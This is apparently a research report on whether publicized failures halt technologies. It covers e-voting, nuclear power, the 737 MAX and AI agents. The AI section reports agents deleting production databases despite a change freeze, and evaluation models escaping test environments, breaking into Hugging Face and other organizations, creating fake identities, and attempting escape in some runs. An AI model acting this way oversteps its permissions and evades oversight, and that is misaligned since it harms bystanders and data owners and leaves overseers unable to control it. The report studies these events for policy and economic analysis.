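Estonia was also lucky with its timing. Less than three weeks after the 2017 election, the government suspended the security certificates of up to 760,000 ID cards until their owners installed an update, according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017). If it had suspended them before the election, most online voters might have had to vote on paper or identify themselves by phone.

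### Why did the three countries react differently?

The outcomes in the three countries differed partly because some failures were easier to repair than others. Estonia could update its cards, while Switzerland needed a corrected system and new rules for checking it. The Dutch machines needed a paper record and shielding, and nobody found a practical way to add both. Backup paper ballots and officials' power to stop electronic voting don't explain the difference, because all three countries had them.

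The legal test mattered too. Estonia's court considered how likely an attack was, and experts had estimated that breaking all the faulty cards would cost about €60 billion. Dutch law required the machines to guarantee secrecy, and a demonstration was enough to show that they didn't.

Several countries had bought Nedap's voting machines, so a second comparison is possible. Ireland judged its machines unfit for elections before the Dutch demonstration. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in March 2009 that using them had been unconstitutional because ordinary citizens could not check the count. In 2008, France stopped more towns from adopting voting machines but let towns that already had them keep using them. The machines were much the same everywhere, so their weaknesses alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

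A court can stop a technology from expanding even when nothing has failed. In November 2026, Estonia's Supreme Court blocked a plan to let people vote by phone in the 2027 parliamentary elections, according to Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia's 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026). Its main objection was that voters would have to get the app from Google's and Apple's stores, whose terms Estonian law does not govern. Estonians can still vote by computer.

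### Did Three Mile Island stop American nuclear power?

American utilities' orders for nuclear reactors collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972, 42 in 1973 and 28 in 1974, followed by 4, 3, 4 and 2 in the years from 1975 to 1978. They later cancelled all 41 reactors ordered from 1974 to 1978. After the accident, no American utility ordered a reactor for about three decades.

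| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975 to 1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979 to 1982 | 0 | 48 |

The early collapse happened mainly because utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, and after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast. Reactors were also taking longer to build and costing far more than planned.

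In the four years before the accident, utilities cancelled about 24 more reactors than they ordered. In the four years from 1979, the figure was about 48. If the earlier pace would otherwise have continued, the accident caused an additional loss of about 24 reactors by the end of 1982. This rough estimate may be too high, because the United States also had two recessions in those years, and interest rates briefly passed 20%, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to build.

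The comparison covers only four years and leaves out any later orders that the accident prevented, which is why it can be so far below the 200 lost reactors that Poberejsky and Gex estimated. Their figure is right only if, without the accident, utilities would have returned to ordering reactors in large numbers even as gas plants became cheaper. A loss of a few dozen reactors seems easier to defend than 200, though neither estimate is precise.

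Cost and the accident are also hard to separate as explanations. After 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, including at plants already half built, so the accident caused some of the later cost overruns. The economic troubles that Hultman and Koomey point to began before the accident but might have been less severe without it.

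The use of nuclear power still grew after the accident. The Commission issued no new operating licenses for about eleven months and then resumed. The number of working reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from about 11% to 19%, as utilities finished plants they had ordered before the accident. When a technology takes a long time to build, its use can keep growing for years after it loses future orders, so electricity output in the 1980s did not show the harm the accident had done.

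### Fukushima and the German phase-out

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Germany, about 9,000 kilometers away, had 17 reactors, which supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. Within days the government ordered the seven oldest to shut down, and an eighth that was already offline never restarted. Parliament voted that summer to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

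How much of this was due to the accident depends on what would have happened without it. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to phasing out nuclear power, probably by the early 2020s. In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, then reversed the extension after Fukushima. If the extension would otherwise have survived, the accident shortened the reactors' operation by about 12 years each. The effect was much smaller if a later government would have repealed the extension, which was a real possibility given the strength of opposition to nuclear power.

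After the Fukushima accident, China stopped approving new plants for 19 months and then resumed building. France kept its reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. Japan had all its reactors offline for nearly two years from September 2013, though it depended on expensive imported fuel to replace them. By the end of 2024, it had restarted 14 of its 54 pre-accident reactors.

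### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to a failure of automation. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading activated it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people on March 10, 2019.

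Regulators let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it on March 13, 2019, and lifted the order 20 months later, on November 18, 2020. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

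The pandemic began in the middle of the grounding, so Boeing's sales figures alone would exaggerate the grounding's effect. Airbus's A320 family is a useful comparison because it competes directly with the 737 and was also on sale during the pandemic.

| Year | Boeing 737s delivered (all versions) | Airbus A320 family delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 | 626 |
| 2019 | 127 | 642 |
| 2020 | 43 | 446 |
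| 2021 | 263 | 483 |
| 2022 | 387 | 516 |
| 2023 | 396 | 571 |

If 737 deliveries had changed in step with Airbus's, Boeing would have delivered about 1,010 of them in 2019 and 2020. It delivered 170, so the grounding held back about 840 planes, or 17 months of deliveries at the 2018 rate. Some of these were only delayed, since Boeing built about 450 planes during the grounding and delivered most of them later. Airbus's factories were already close to their limits, so extra Airbus deliveries to Boeing's customers probably don't inflate the estimate much.

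Orders recovered faster than deliveries. Boeing took 675 net orders for the 737 in 2018. In 2020 customers cancelled more than 600 orders for the MAX, many because the pandemic had left airlines short of money or because late deliveries let them cancel without a penalty. In 2021 customers placed more than 700 new orders. Airlines had few alternatives, since a new customer for the A320 had to wait several years.

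Deliveries were still below the 2018 level in 2025, at 447. The crashes were only part of the cause, because Boeing also had manufacturing defects. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, after which the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month. The failures delayed one company's plane by years, but they did not slow air travel, which reached a record number of passengers in 2019, or lead airlines to give up automated flight controls.

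A Concorde supersonic airliner crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and Concorde did not carry paying passengers again until November 2001. Air France and British Airways retired it two years later. It had been out of service for less time than the MAX, but it had less commercial support because only two airlines flew it, maintenance was expensive, and demand for its costly tickets had fallen.

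### What do the stopped technologies have in common?

| Case | Who restricted it | Harm | Demand before the failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | Minister and court | No known fraud from the flaws | Almost universal use, modest benefit | Ended |
| Swiss internet voting | Swiss Post, under federal oversight | No known fraud | Limited trials | Four-year halt |
| Estonian internet voting | Nobody before the election | No known fraud | Growing | Continued |
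| US nuclear power | Regulator, for about a year | No confirmed deaths | Few orders, many cancellations | No orders for about 30 years |
| German nuclear power | Government and parliament | None in Germany | Politically disputed | Ended in 2023 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Aviation regulators | 346 deaths | Strong | 20-month halt |
| Concorde | Aviation regulators | 113 deaths | Weak | 15-month halt, then retired |

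Most halts involved a body with the power to stop the technology, but such bodies don't always use that power. Estonia's electoral committee could have cancelled online voting and didn't, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash killed 189 people. California's regulators took away Cruise's permit but left Waymo's in place. American nuclear power is the main case of a halt without a ban. The regulator never banned new reactors, but utilities stopped buying them. A technology can therefore lose its market without being banned, at least when its economics are already bad.

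Every halted technology also had a substitute. Voters had paper ballots, utilities had coal and gas, and airlines had other planes. A substitute makes a halt less disruptive and so easier for a government to order. But knowing that a technology has a substitute barely helps predict a halt, because most technologies have one. Estonians could vote on paper, bank customers could visit a branch, and Waymo's passengers could call an ordinary taxi. Japan shut down its reactors even though replacing their power was very expensive, so the lack of an inexpensive substitute does not always prevent a halt.

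Mass harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop or delay a technology. It seems to explain why regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash. But the Dutch abandoned voting machines without a proven case of the fraud they feared, and Germany closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In all three cases, people feared a large harm that they could not avoid by their own choices. A bank customer who distrusts a website can stop using it, but voters have to live with an election result even if they distrust the machines that counted the votes.

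Weak demand is a poor guide to whether a technology will be halted, but a better guide to how the halt ends. Aviation regulators grounded both the MAX and Concorde, and only the MAX had thousands of orders waiting when it returned. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, so they had little reason to start again. The Dutch voting machines fit this pattern less well because almost everyone used them, but they offered only a small advantage over paper, mainly faster results and less work for officials. How much people would lose by going without a technology may matter more than how many people use it.

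The length of a halt also depends on how long it takes to convince the gatekeeper that the problem is fixed. Boeing had a first version of its software fix within months, but regulators then also examined other systems and pilot training. Swiss Post had to open its system to years of outside testing. Waymo's recalls, by contrast, usually required no halt.

### How far can seven cases be trusted?

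These seven cases are a small, non-random sample. The report includes six because something stopped, and Estonia as a contrast with the Netherlands and Switzerland. They show that a publicized failure can halt a technology, but not how often that happens. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of all serious failures, including the many that people forgot because nothing followed. The four surviving technologies were chosen because they survived, so combining the two groups would not give a meaningful rate either.

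The cases aren't fully independent. Dutch and German campaigners against voting machines exchanged ideas, so the two countries' decisions are weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be. The entries in the demand and harm columns are also partly judgments, and it is easy to call demand weak once a technology has failed.

The more reliable evidence comes from comparing cases that have much in common, such as Nedap's machines in several countries, Fukushima's effects in Germany and France, and the MAX after its first and second crashes. These comparisons suggest that the same or a very similar failure can stop a technology in one case and leave it running in another. The difference comes partly from what the law required officials to prove. Engineers cannot change these legal requirements, and a forecast based only on the severity of a failure would not account for them.

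## Have AI agent incidents slowed businesses' use of agents?

Most businesses need no permit to use an AI agent, so an incident can slow adoption mainly by making them more cautious or by leading suppliers to restrict what their agents can do. Agents also have a short track record, so each early failure should change businesses' view of the risk more than another breach at a bank would change their view of banks.

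### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to the agent's messages, the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

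In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Leib's (2026) *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours. The disruption also affected the rental businesses, whose reservations were in the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss," but Railway, which hosted the database, recovered it. Railway's Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back.

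The incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved agents that were being tested. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face and entered four accounts on other services. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no effect on OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

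The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. At one, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The second, a security company, lost credentials. At the third, the model broke into an application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. By July 30 Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

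On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed an error by Irregular, an outside testing company (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's three incidents had also involved Irregular's test environment. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists two more cases from the same week. In one, an Anthropic model created fake online identities to get malicious code approved. In the other, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI left its test environment to look up answers.

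*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm, and the count includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's six runs.

Even a low rate of misbehavior produces many incidents over so many tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not solve the task any other way, so a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But some of the incidents reported that month did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

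The break-ins disclosed in July and August mostly harmed bystanders, and businesses that used agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta generally lost nothing. The models were also running without some of the safeguards in commercial products, and Anthropic says these would have blocked what its models did. A business that read about the Hugging Face break-in could therefore reasonably keep using its own agent. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS are closer to the risks a business faces, because they involved ordinary products doing routine work.

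### What do businesses report in surveys?

Surveys of managers and security staff suggest that businesses are very cautious about agents. The Apono figures below come from an article in the trade magazine 24x7, which was published without a sample size. The other figures come from the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026).

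| Survey | Respondents | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apono, 2026 | Cybersecurity leaders | 98% said security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects | Software that controls access to systems |
| Sinch, 2026 | 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries | 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent | Communications services |
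| Cloud Security Alliance, fall 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year | Security software for agents (Zenity) |
| ServiceNow, 2026 | Cybersecurity leaders | 88% of UK firms had had an agent-related security incident in the past year | Business software, including agents |

None of these results shows how businesses reacted to publicized incidents. Apono's respondents reported the effect of security concerns in general, which many of them probably had before any agent deleted a database. Sinch's respondents described their own companies' agents, and the most common reason for a rollback was the exposure of customer data. The Cloud Security Alliance and ServiceNow figures count incidents regardless of what the company did afterwards.

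Apono's 98% also combines the 77% of respondents who reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny with the 21% who reported significant delays or a reduced scope. Security leaders routinely add review steps, and these need not cause much delay. The 21% is therefore the better estimate of how often security concerns seriously held projects back, though some of those projects may have started on time with a narrower task.

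Sinch found that 74% of companies had withdrawn an agent and 62% had agents in production. If both percentages describe the same companies, at least 36% had withdrawn an agent and were still running one. Sinch also found that 98% were increasing their spending on AI in 2026. Among companies with the most developed rules for managing AI, 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch attributes this higher share to these companies noticing failures sooner. They may also have run more agents for longer, which would have given them more occasions to withdraw one.

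Frequent incidents can be a sign of heavy use. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organizations said that more than half of their employees regularly used agents. An organization with hundreds of agents is more likely to have had an incident than one with two, just as confident users of online banking reported more identity theft. Kelly reports ServiceNow's view that deployments were accelerating while incidents surged. The two surveys covered different groups of companies and may have defined an incident differently, so the increase from 47% to 88% between them does not show a trend.

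Most of the sponsors profit when businesses worry about agents. Apono's report recommends stronger controls on identity and access, which Apono sells. Zenity paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance analyzed the answers. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceeded their permissions at nine in ten organizations. The survey's figure was 53%. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who said this never happened.

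Sinch has less to gain from fear about agents, but its survey also produced a result that favors its sponsor. It found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than spending or governance did. The surveys are still decent evidence that security staff often slow or restrict agents, but they don't reliably show how much this reduces adoption.

### Did measured use change after the two deletions?

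No public data series tracks how many agents businesses use. The closest substitutes measure the use of any kind of AI, business spending on it, or the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for).

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share using it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Only the last two months of that year came after the deletion of Lemkin's database. In November the Bureau broadened its question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function. Poleg warns against reading the resulting jump as growth. The survey therefore has only about four months of comparable data after the deletion, too little to show a gradual slowdown.

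The survey is more useful for the PocketOS incident because it also records whether businesses expect to use AI within six months. This gives a rough estimate of what use would have been without the incident. Before an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April, more than 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% actually used it between December and early May, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter.

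Businesses therefore adopted AI about as fast as they had expected, but such expectations are not very reliable. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of AI users to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The survey also counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank with hundreds of agents, so even a sharp drop in the use of agents might not show up in it.

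The same comparison would be a better test of the summer disclosures. In the first months of 2026, before they could have known about the Hugging Face incident, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. If the share using AI in the second half of the year is clearly lower, that would be a reason to suspect that the disclosures had some effect.

### What changed after July 2026?

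Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, publishes monthly figures on AI spending by more than 85,000 US companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of them paid for an AI product in September 2026, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports 56.8% for October. The share rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and about one point in October, so businesses were not giving up AI altogether.

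These companies are not typical, as the much lower Census figures show. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how much a company uses the tools it pays for. A company that switched off all its agents but kept a chatbot subscription would still count as an adopter.

Other measures changed much more, and in different directions. The table's July spending figure comes from SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), the Sunday figures from Stevens's *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), and the Stripe figures from Tedeschi's *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (2026). Anthropic's growth rates come from its securities filing of November 2, 2026.

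| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI spending by Ramp's customers | 42% in July | 1.65% in October |
| Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department | 0.8% in June | 13.3% in October |
| Sunday's share of the tokens businesses use in a week | 9.8% in late 2025 | 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Yearly pace of revenue growth at AI companies that use the payment service Stripe | 140% a few months earlier | About 80% in the 13 weeks to November 8 |
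| Anthropic's revenue growth over the previous quarter | About 144% in the second quarter | About 47% in the third quarter |

The slowdown in spending fits the timing of the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them in the last eleven days of July, and spending by Ramp's customers grew only 1.5% across August and September. But SnipVote attributes the slowdown to price cuts, because the two companies had cut some of their prices roughly in half while token use kept rising. If every price had fallen by half, flat spending would mean that use had doubled.

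Prices kept falling in the autumn. Kharazian reports that the average price per token fell 21% in a month while spending rose 1.65%, which implies that use grew by about 29% (1.0165 / 0.79). The figure is rough because some spending goes to subscriptions and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Still, businesses were clearly buying more AI work every month after the disclosures. They might have bought more without the incidents, but price cuts this large make a modest loss of demand almost impossible to detect.

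A loss of demand could have led suppliers to cut prices, but competition is a simpler explanation. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) cites the arrival of capable, cheaper models as a reason for lower spending.

Ramp's figures for the heaviest users are less reliable because reports based on them conflict. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives that amount as the median for the top 1% of companies in July, and Kharazian gives $10,200 for October, up 9% from September. These figures suggest that spending grew rapidly throughout the disclosures, but SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) uses the same index and reports that these companies' spending peaked in July. Ramp may have revised its data or changed its method between editions, so the July and October figures should not be compared.

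There is little sign in Ramp's data that businesses reacted by leaving the suppliers whose models had misbehaved. In October, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI held at 40.6%. That share had leveled off by early 2026, well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's share rose 1.1 points to 44.8%, despite the company's own incidents. The share paying SpaceX's AI division, which was not among the three companies that disclosed break-ins in July and August, rose 2.2 points to 6.3%.

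### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The growth rates in its filing imply about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Revenue therefore rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third.

The growth rate fell mostly because revenue started from a larger base. If revenue had risen by another $6.8 billion in the third quarter, growth would still have dropped from 144% to 59%. Actual growth was 47%, a difference of about $1.4 billion in revenue. According to SnipVote, Anthropic's filing puts the effect of price cuts at about $600 million. That leaves roughly $800 million, or about 5% of the quarter's revenue, for all other causes.

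Incidents may be one of several causes. Customers also had more cheap models to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on few buyers, with 1% of the companies in Ramp's data accounting for 80% of the revenue the two receive, so a spending limit at a handful of large technology companies could produce a gap of this size.

The $800 million estimate depends on the assumption that revenue would otherwise have risen by the same dollar amount as in the spring. If revenue had instead grown by another 144%, it would have reached $28 billion, and the gap would be $11 billion. The lower estimate is more sensible because no company can keep up such a rate for long, but neither estimate measures what would have happened without the incidents.

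An agent running on Anthropic's model deleted PocketOS's database in the same quarter as the 144% growth. If incidents caused the third-quarter slowdown, there must be a reason this one, which involved a paying customer, had no visible effect. One possible reason is that the break-in at Hugging Face was far more alarming.

Revenue growth also slowed at other AI companies. Tedeschi's index covers nearly 20,000 of them, including makers of image generators, which carry little of the risk that agents do. The typical company in the index grew at a consistent rate throughout 2026, so the slowdown was probably concentrated among the larger ones. With separate figures for companies that sell agents and those that sell other AI products, researchers could make a difference-in-differences estimate of the incidents' effect. In September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models. The pause may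 reduce what businesses can buy later, but it came too late to explain a slowdown in August.

### Delay, narrower permissions or abandonment?

A worried business can postpone an agent, restrict what it may do, or give it up. These reactions have very different effects on adoption.

There is least evidence that businesses have stopped using agents altogether. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use Replit's agent for real work, but soon described the experience to Fortune as part of "a long and nuanced journey." In November 2026, the website of his company, SaaStr, was advertising a guide to AI agents. Two technology founders are not typical customers, and SaaStr has a commercial interest in AI. Both men had also recovered their data, which probably made it easier to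 keep using AI.

Customer support is a better test, since the agents that Sinch's respondents had withdrawn dealt with customers. Support departments' share of AI spending rose about sixteenfold between June and October, when they should have been spending less on AI if companies were giving up such agents for good. Kharazian thinks these departments may be deploying customer service chatbots. Companies seem to withdraw agents that fail and then deploy others.

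Suppliers, at least, have restricted what agents can do. Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones and began work on a mode that limits the agent to planning. Railway now delays deletions, including those requested through the older route that the agent had used. TechTarget advises businesses to consider what an agent might do once connected to their systems, and how quickly they could stop it. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that limiting agents may even help adoption by giving users more control.

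The Sunday figures suggest that businesses still keep agents under close supervision. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Sunday's actual share was 6.3%, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

Businesses may have used agents more on Sundays even though Sunday's share of use fell from 9.8%. If total use doubled over the period, Sunday use still grew by about 29%. The share may have fallen because ordinary office workers began using AI on weekdays. The figures don't show whether the fall began before or after July. Fear of incidents is one possible reason for keeping people in charge, but unreliable results or a lack of suitable tasks would have the same effect.

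Delay is the hardest reaction to measure. Apono's percentages don't include how long the delays lasted, but their overall effect could be small. For example, if the 21% of businesses with significant delays waited six months and the 77% with moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny waited one month, the average delay would be about two months, even though 98% of businesses had slowed down. The delay in overall agent use would be longer if the 21% included the largest users.

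Suppliers kept introducing agents after the first disclosure. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta launched its first coding agent two weeks after OpenAI's announcement and one day before admitting to a break-in of its own.

### How did insurers and contracts respond?

Some insurers began limiting their exposure to AI before the incidents of 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. Insurers particularly worry that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

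Other insurers saw a market in covering AI risks. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering coverage, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for agents with audits against a safety standard. All of these changes came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't have been a response to it.

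Businesses generally don't need insurance to run an agent, so an insurance exclusion doesn't stop them from using one. But they have to pay for any damage the agent causes, which matters most to small companies and to those whose customers demand proof of insurance. These companies may keep their agents away from payments and customer records, where mistakes would cost the most.

The PocketOS case also shows why contracts matter. Crane blamed both Cursor's agent and Railway's lack of a confirmation step. Railway's chief executive called the agent a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had given full access. Because Railway recovered the data, the companies did not have to settle who would pay for its loss. Standard software contracts usually cap what a supplier owes, often at a year's fees or less, so a small customer could recover only a fraction of the cost of a lost database.

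The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sent alerts to organizations that deploy agents soon after both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer disclosures. It cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern, but it considered the risk no longer hypothetical. It is unclear how many businesses have since changed their contracts.

Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on the outside companies it relies on. It attributes its models' internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A contract can address that problem by naming who must confirm before each test that the internet connection is closed.

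## Have AI incidents moved developers and governments to act?

Developers or governments may respond to an incident even if customers do not. Decades of research in political science suggest that a disaster's size only partly explains whether it leads to new laws.

### How does a disaster lead to a new law?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls an event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), he describes such events as sudden and fairly rare. They do harm, or suggest that greater harm may follow, and they affect a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time, so officials and companies have little time to agree on a reassuring account.

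Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended partly on who was ready to use the event to press for action. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pushed for measures to reduce the damage from the next one. No group of experts was as well organized around hurricanes, and politicians mostly discussed relief for the victims.

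John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) divides policymaking into three streams that usually develop separately: the problems officials notice, the solutions experts have worked out, and politics, including the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when a visible problem, a ready solution and favorable politics coincide. These moments pass quickly, so someone has to be ready to present the solution as the answer to the problem.

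The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, ended a deadlock in Congress over proposals that already existed. Lawmakers had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

Kingdon's theory explains laws better than it predicts them, because favorable politics are much easier to recognize once a law has passed. But it does give a reason to doubt that a worse disaster will always produce a stronger response.

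### Why did Chernobyl lead to treaties when Three Mile Island didn't?

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Within five months, governments had negotiated two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the other covers emergency assistance.

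The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not lead to a treaty. It released little radiation and did no harm abroad. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident had mostly revealed weaknesses that the United States could fix under its own laws. American utilities founded an institute that inspects nuclear plants and compares their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up an association modeled on that institute.

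People who study AI governance often compare these accidents with the discovery of the ozone hole and with recent pandemics. Five conditions seem to help a warning lead to an international agreement:

- An institution that can draft a treaty already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had both the Soviet Union and the United States as members, and had already published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance.
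- The cause is clear. Scientists could trace the fallout to one reactor, whereas they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests are sufficiently aligned.
- A solution is available.

The ozone hole met all five conditions. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the United Nations had a forum for the talks, and DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to profit from substitutes.

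Pandemics had weaker results. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to revise health regulations, and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to no new treaty. COVID-19 led to a pandemic agreement in 2025, but the agreement took more than three years to negotiate, gives nobody the power to enforce it and does not include the United States.

People picked these cases by hand because they are well documented and often come up in discussions of AI, so they are not a random sample, though they include failures as well as successes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only about half a dozen cases, so many other explanations would fit equally well. Some of the judgments also depend on hindsight. For example, few people in early 1986 would have described Soviet and American interests as aligned.

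The Fukushima accident of 2011 is a further reason for caution. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the IAEA was still in place, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. This may be because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gap.

The Chernobyl conventions also required fairly little of governments, which had to warn their neighbors about accidents but could build and run as many reactors as before. A treaty on reporting dangerous AI incidents would be similar. A treaty to stop companies from building more capable AI would require far more, so the speed of the Chernobyl talks is weak evidence that governments could agree on one quickly.

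### Would a visible AI disaster bring a pause?

Some people who want AI development to slow down think a limited disaster could bring about the slowdown that arguments have not. Governments are reluctant to restrict a profitable technology over a danger nobody has seen, but after a disaster they would be responding to a known failure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that much stronger action may eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

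*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that an AI incident could move governments to act. It notes that after the September 11 attacks, the US government overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

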